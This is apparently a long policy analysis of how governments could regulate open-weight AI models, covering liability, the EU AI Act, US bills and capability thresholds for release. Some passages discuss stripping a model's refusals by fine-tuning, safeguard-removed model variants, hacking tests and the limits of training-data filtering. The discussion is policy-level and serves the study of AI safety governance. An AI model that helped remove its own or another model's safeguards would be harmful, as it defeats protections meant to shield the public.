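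The shutdown duty alarmed developers and users of open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. Legislators had by then limited the duty to models under the developer's own control, so a company would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. This answered the objection, but it also meant the duty gave no protection once the weights were public.

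Responsibility for modified versions was a harder problem for open developers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have taken on none of these duties, which would have stayed with the original developer. This would have spared startups, but an open developer would have had to show that its model was reasonably safe even after strangers had modified it, while a closed developer could have shown reasonable care by monitoring its customers. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights.

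That effect would have been partly deliberate and partly justified. Developers can test the effects of malicious fine-tuning before releasing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a company that spends $100 million on training could afford to do so if the law required it. Startups would be harmed indirectly, by having fewer free models or getting them later.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones could be equally dangerous. A successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them to release weights or require them to be able to shut down their models.

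The European Union has a broader liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. It makes AI developers liable for defective systems in the same way as other manufacturers, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a startup that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects and cannot pass the cost to the volunteers who wrote it. A large closed developer can promise to cover its customers' legal costs, so strict liability may push cautious businesses towards closed models even though open ones are legal.

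All these rules are hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no assets in the country. A victim of an attack may also be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Courts can reach local hosts more easily, so proposals about foreign models tend to target hosting instead.

### An antitrust exemption in return for weights

Leading American developers want a safe harbour from antitrust law, meaning a promise that it will not penalise them for cooperating against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes granting one only to developers that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

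This would address one of the startups' problems, which is that they cannot plan around the next American open release because such releases are voluntary and irregular. Under the scheme, they would know roughly when to expect a new model and could choose among American hosts.

The bargain has weaknesses on both sides. Rivals that discuss threats together may also learn about one another's prices or release plans, so the exemption would need narrow limits. If the schedule let the published models trail the closed ones by a year, Chinese models three months behind would still be the better choice for most buyers. A company that does not want to give its work away might prefer that its model fail the risk evaluation, since it could then keep the exemption without publishing anything. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the company to release a safer model instead.

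The scheme would do nothing to keep dangerous foreign weights from attackers. Its safety benefits would come from the evaluations and from whatever the companies achieved by cooperating.

### Procurement limits

Governments can most easily restrict their own purchases. Texas barred DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same the next month. The two House committees that reported in November 2026 want to keep Chinese models out of all federal contract work.

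A procurement ban applies only to agencies and the companies that sell to them. It can protect official data and reduce the risk from models with hidden faults, but it barely affects misuse, because everyone else can still download the models. It can still affect competition outside government, since a contractor may drop Chinese models from all its products instead of maintaining two versions. Small contractors would also have to find out which base model each tool they buy is built on, while large ones already have compliance staff to do this.

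American developers would gain protected customers. That could help pay for the American open-weight models that startups want, or it could let closed developers charge agencies more. Agencies could make the first result more likely by asking bidders for models that more than one company can host.

### Whether weights are protected speech

Any American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The closest precedents concern computer code, and they support different answers.

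In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that they unconstitutionally restrained speech in advance. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

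Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but people don't learn a developer's ideas by reading 2.8 trillion numbers that training software set automatically. But researchers do study weights, and publishing them is a way to share a scientific result. A court that followed *Corley* could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on what a model can do, but only if the government showed that the restriction did not go much further than necessary. A rule covering models that have shown in tests that they can attack computer networks would have a better chance than a ban on every model above a certain size.

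A ban on Chinese weights would also raise a First Amendment problem, because Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, even though Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in Beijing. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Congress has also barred the president from using his main sanctions power to block "informational materials". Harvard Law Review notes that a litigant has already used this argument on behalf of Fable's outputs. Hosts of Chinese models could make a similar argument about weights if the Treasury imposed sanctions.

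Vagle recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It required the censor, within a short fixed time, to either approve the film or go to court and prove that the law could forbid it. The court hearing the case then had to rule promptly. Other decisions require licensing officials to follow definite standards, so that they cannot refuse permission for reasons of their own.

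For weights, this would mean a published test, a deadline for the agency, and the right to release the model if the agency did nothing. The agency would carry the burden of proof. These protections would also suit competition policy, because small developers are the least able to survive an open-ended delay and clear standards make it harder for an incumbent to influence the result. They could reduce safety, because a short deadline may not allow enough time for laboratory trials in biology and the government could lose when the evidence is uncertain.

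Courts can let the government block publication in advance when the feared harm is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. An order against an American developer's weights could end the same way if a Chinese developer released an equally capable model first.

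## Letting capability decide what may be released

People on both sides of the dispute have proposed using tests to determine which weights developers may publish. Developers could freely publish any model that tests below a set level of danger, but would have to keep a more dangerous model closed or prove that its safeguards work. In mid-2026 such a rule would probably have allowed the cheap open models that put pressure on prices for simple work, but blocked the ones that competed for advanced coding work. Neither the EU nor the US federal government had such a rule in early December, and an American rule could not have stopped the strongest open models without China's agreement.

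### Three forms of the compromise

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiered release, in which a model's tested risk determines who gets access to it. Public bodies such as AISI would write the tests and set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. The developer would then present a "safety case", which makes a precise claim about the model's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for it. There would be several levels of access:

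- **Open download:** anyone could have the weights of most models.
- **Vetted download:** credentialed researchers could have the weights of a model that exceeds the threshold but has clear scientific value. Health databases such as UK Biobank already check users in a similar way.
- **Sandbox:** researchers could experiment with a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights.
- **No open access:** some models might be too dangerous for any of these, even if that left most of the world without them.

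Vetted download is the weakest of these options, because a single leak, such as the leak of the first Llama, makes a model permanently public. Sandboxes are safer, but a startup can't run a product in one.

Governments could instead let developers publish a model a fixed time after the first closed model with the same dangerous abilities went on sale. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Claude Mythos 5, which has similar hacking ability. A six-month rule would have held it back for about six more weeks, and a 12-month rule until June 2027. Open models could keep improving under such a rule, and software makers would know how long they had to fix flaws. Defenders against biological weapons need years, so they would gain much less. A closed developer could also slow its open rivals by using a new model only internally, unless the delay ran from the date testers first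 found the ability.

Closed developers favour mandatory testing of both open and closed models, which Amodei called for in July. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. But a duty to test does not determine which models may be released unless the law also specifies which results block a release and who decides.

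### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the compromise than any other existing law, but it uses computing power to identify risky models and leaves most of the judgement about danger to developers. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt only from the documentation duties.

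This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act does not forbid developers from publishing the weights.

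Training compute is a poor measure of danger. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters it uses per token, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 was built, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, which changed the politics of open weights, would therefore not have been subject to the EU's duties for systemic risk unless the Commission had designated it.

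The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrowed the open-source exemption. A licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or makes large users seek separate permission, so DeepSeek's MIT licence passes and Kimi K3's fails. This favours the licences that help competition most. The guidelines also say that people who modify a model normally take on its developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. That spares startups that fine-tune models, but also anyone who strips out a model's refusals, because doing so takes far less computing.

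A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Because developers can hardly monitor models after publishing them, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, according to Özcan and colleagues. They worry that Europe could still scrutinise closed models rigorously while similarly capable open ones are released with little oversight.

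The duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot remove private copies of published weights.

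### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
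| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts publishing the weights of an existing model as a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Under that rule, Meta could not have relied on its tests of Muse Spark as a closed service if it had later published the weights.

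The developer would have to publish a report on the modified model "before, or concurrently with" its release. If the report and the weights came out together, officials would learn of a danger only after people had begun downloading the weights. Congress could fix this by requiring the report some weeks before the release of open weights.

The duties in the July text also depend on a company's size. Every developer of a covered model must publish the report. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must undergo continuous outside assessment. This protects small developers from heavy costs, but a company that had spent $900 million could publish a very dangerous model without any outside check.

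A model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open, the most capable American open-weight model of October 2026, uses 42 billion parameters per token. By the estimate used above, it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 400 trillion tokens, so it might not be covered unless Meta used a great deal of computing in later stages of training. The July text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, although better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

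Two of its definitions would help balance the competing arguments. Information from a model does not count as a catastrophic risk if people can get much the same from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous information because another chatbot already supplies it, which would help prevent the gradual build-up of risk described earlier. The text also treats a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it. An assessor could count lower prices and new competitors among those benefits, and would have reason to give more weight to a model that challenged a dominant firm than to another cheap email-sorting model in a market that already had many.

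The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on new findings. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. These limits would protect a small developer from an indefinite suspension, but an order issued after publication would not stop downloaded copies from working.

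The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, would require a licence for each advanced model. Officials could approve a closed model's release and withdraw that approval later. They could stop an open model only before its release, so they would probably demand more evidence from its developer.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a minimum standard that states could exceed. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability covered copies that other people run or alter, few companies would risk publishing a capable model. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Moonshot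 keeps the pace at which it followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, it could release six more models in that time.

Two other bills show how much the wording matters for open weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal that would prohibit release, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers cannot do that to copies other people run, so the bill would in effect ban open release of those systems if it covered those copies.

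### How a threshold would have worked for Kimi K3

Suppose the law banned publishing the weights of any model that, with its refusals removed, completed AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, at least once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, so Moonshot could not have published the weights. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro never completed it, so the law would have allowed their release.

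AISI and CAISI carried out the real tests of K3, so governments already have people who can do this work. But ten attempts are too few, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and passing the test. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At $42 per attempt, roughly what a successful run with K3.1 Pro cost AISI on a different network, 29 attempts would cost about $1,200.

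The computing needed to test a model is cheap, but skilled staff, realistic test networks and serious attempts to bring out the model's hidden abilities cost much more. The researchers who used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox spent over $100,000. A company that trained a model like K3 could afford that, but a startup that had only fine-tuned one might not be able to. Governments could pay for the tests, or exempt fine-tuned versions of approved models unless the new training involved hacking or dangerous biology.

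Waiting for a test result could cost a small developer more than the test itself. A startup that spends $500,000 a month loses $1.5 million waiting three months for a result. A firm deadline would help it more than a lower fee, but the agency would need enough staff to meet the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise says that CAISI's capacity would determine how much force a testing requirement had. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

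Blocking the release of K3's weights would have hurt the hosts that wanted to sell it, and their customers. The cheapest host later charged $9.60 per million output tokens, compared with Moonshot's $15, so a customer generating 100 million output tokens a month would have missed out on saving up to $540 a month. Firms that must keep data on their own computers would have had to stay with GLM-5.2. Moonshot could still have sold K3 as a service, within the limits of its computing power.

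Keeping K3 closed would not have made it safe either, because its safeguards did not stop any of the attacks in the official tests. A criminal could have tried the same requests through Moonshot's own service. The rule would also have to require closed services to monitor use and refuse harmful requests effectively. Otherwise it would reduce competition between hosts without doing much to prevent misuse.

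### The competition that would remain

The models that probably did most to lower prices in July 2026 would have passed this test. OpenAI made its largest cut to a small model that competed with V4-Pro and the even cheaper V4 Flash. V4-Pro did not come close to finishing the simulated attack, and V4 Flash is a smaller model from the same family. Companies that translate text, sort email or summarise support calls could therefore have kept nearly all their savings.

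Businesses that need advanced coding agents would have lost much more, because K3 and GLM-5.3, the open models best suited to that work in mid-2026, were also the best at hacking. K3 would have failed the test, and GLM-5.3 almost certainly would have too. The overlap between coding and hacking skills is hard to avoid, because finding a bug and finding a way into a system both require understanding unfamiliar code, and both benefit from an agent that can work for hours without losing track.

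Suppose a startup could run a coding agent on K3 for $4,000 a month and would pay $2,000 more for a closed model's extra ability. The closed model's developer can charge it at most $6,000. If the threshold removes K3, the best remaining open model might cost only $1,500, but the startup might now pay $8,000 more for the closed one, which raises the limit to $9,500. Cheaper open models are still available, but they don't do this job well enough to keep the price as low as K3 did.

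A fixed threshold would widen this gap every year, because closed models would keep improving while open ones could not exceed the permitted level of hacking ability. Competition between closed developers would still hold prices down somewhat, but a few companies can all tighten their terms, and their customers cannot keep an old version or take it elsewhere. A delay tied to the frontier would do less damage, because open developers could eventually release models at each new level of ability.

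### Making up for the lost competition

When a model is blocked from open release, governments could restore some of the lost competition by requiring its developer to license it on equal terms to several independent hosts. The hosts would have to secure the weights and monitor their customers, but they could undercut one another as hosts of open models do.

Every extra host gives thieves another place to steal the weights. If each host had an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with five hosts and 28% with 16, the number that hosted DeepSeek-V3. Officials would probably choose a few hosts with excellent security, which are likely to include the largest cloud companies. An access duty could therefore lower the price of models while strengthening the firms that control computing power.

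Price caps would be harder to run. A regulator would need to know what a model cost to train and serve, and the model might be out of date before the regulator finished its calculations. A cap set too low would also discourage investment in the next model. Simpler rules could require developers to offer similar customers the same terms and to give several months' notice before raising prices or retiring a model. Those rules would address Khan's complaint about the "arbitrary whims" of closed developers without a regulator having to calculate a fair price.

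Publicly funded computing would help new companies train models, which free weights don't do. But a newcomer whose model exceeded the capability threshold could not release its weights either, so the funding would add closed competitors at the top of the market and open ones further down.

Hedlin suggests paying for open models instead. The US government would promise a set sum to American developers whose open models met objective standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The payments would reward developers for making a model as useful as possible without crossing the threshold, and give them an income that competing hosts could not take away. Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell American open developers the right to train on their models' outputs. The contracts could exclude answers about hacking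 and dangerous biology.

Congress is considering a cheaper measure, a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Promotion could help customers find models below a capability threshold, but it would not replace those above it.

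### Where a threshold could fail

Hacking tests produce a clear result because a model either breaks into a network or does not. No comparable test exists for biological weapons, and even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. Written exams are quicker, but a high score doesn't show that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should license private testers because adequate tests don't exist yet. Competing testers might develop better tests, but until they do, a biology threshold would sometimes block harmless models and allow dangerous ones.

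Users can also make a model more dangerous after it passes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already has thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Testers can allow for this by removing the model's refusals and training it to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But they cannot test it with agent software that nobody has written yet. The threshold would therefore have to be somewhat below the level that officials fear, and widening that margin would block a greater number of useful models.

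Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss without outside oversight and against other available models, which they call "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable tests. A public threshold would at least hold all three companies to the same standard, if the American and Chinese governments both enforced it.

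Companies will try to influence the threshold. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given members of Congress a draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had been making since June.

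Such a high threshold would make it harder for the government to repeat its June order against Anthropic, but it would also protect open developers from being blocked for minor risks. The word "imminent" suits closed models better than open ones. A published model might contribute to an attack two years later, when the developer could no longer do anything about it, so a rule for open weights should cover harm over a longer period.

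Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator with only five possible clients still has a reason to please them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the government could assign the evaluators. Publishing the threshold and the test results would make favouritism easier to detect. A competition authority could also report on which companies a proposed threshold would exclude.

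The most serious weakness of an American capability threshold is that it would not bind foreign developers. It would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, though it could have stopped an American company from publishing an equivalent. Congress could let American developers publish a model once an equally capable one was freely available anywhere. That would preserve competition and give attackers little they didn't already have, but the least cautious country would then set the standard for everyone.

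China's proposed export tiers would let Beijing review important models before publication, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on what to test. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Hedlin argues that an agreement on open models would be easier to reach if both countries had leading ones, since both would then give something up. If the United States had none, its proposal could look like an attempt to hold back China's industry.

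### Models without the dangerous knowledge

A developer could avoid some of these problems by making sure that a model never learns the dangerous material. An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains access to the knowledge they blocked, but has to supply anything the model never learned.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with protections added after training.

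An attack of that size is still small for a well-funded group. By the estimate above, it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in under ten hours. Collecting the right text would be harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less against experts than against people who don't know what to look for.

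Filters can leave much of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. In an experiment published by Anthropic in August 2025, a filter reduced a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have yielded 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over chance. It did not significantly harm the model's other abilities.

Modular training is meant to handle missed documents by keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues describe one method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). During training, text labelled as dangerous changes only certain weights. What the model learns from related, unlabelled text also tends to end up in those weights, which the developer deletes after training. The researchers used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia.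 Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as restoring it after a standard method of making a trained model forget.

This could help competition as well as safety. A developer could train one model, sell the complete version to vetted biologists as a monitored service, and publish the rest. Most startups would lose nothing they needed. But the published experiments used models far smaller than K3, and AISI's finding about protein models suggests that fine-tuning may restore the missing knowledge in some cases.

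Hacking is much harder to remove than virology, because it depends on the same programming ability that customers want. A developer could leave collections of working exploits out of the training data, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs could still work out many attacks by itself. Filtering could therefore make it safer to publish models that would otherwise fail a biology test, but advanced coding models would still reach the cyber threshold.
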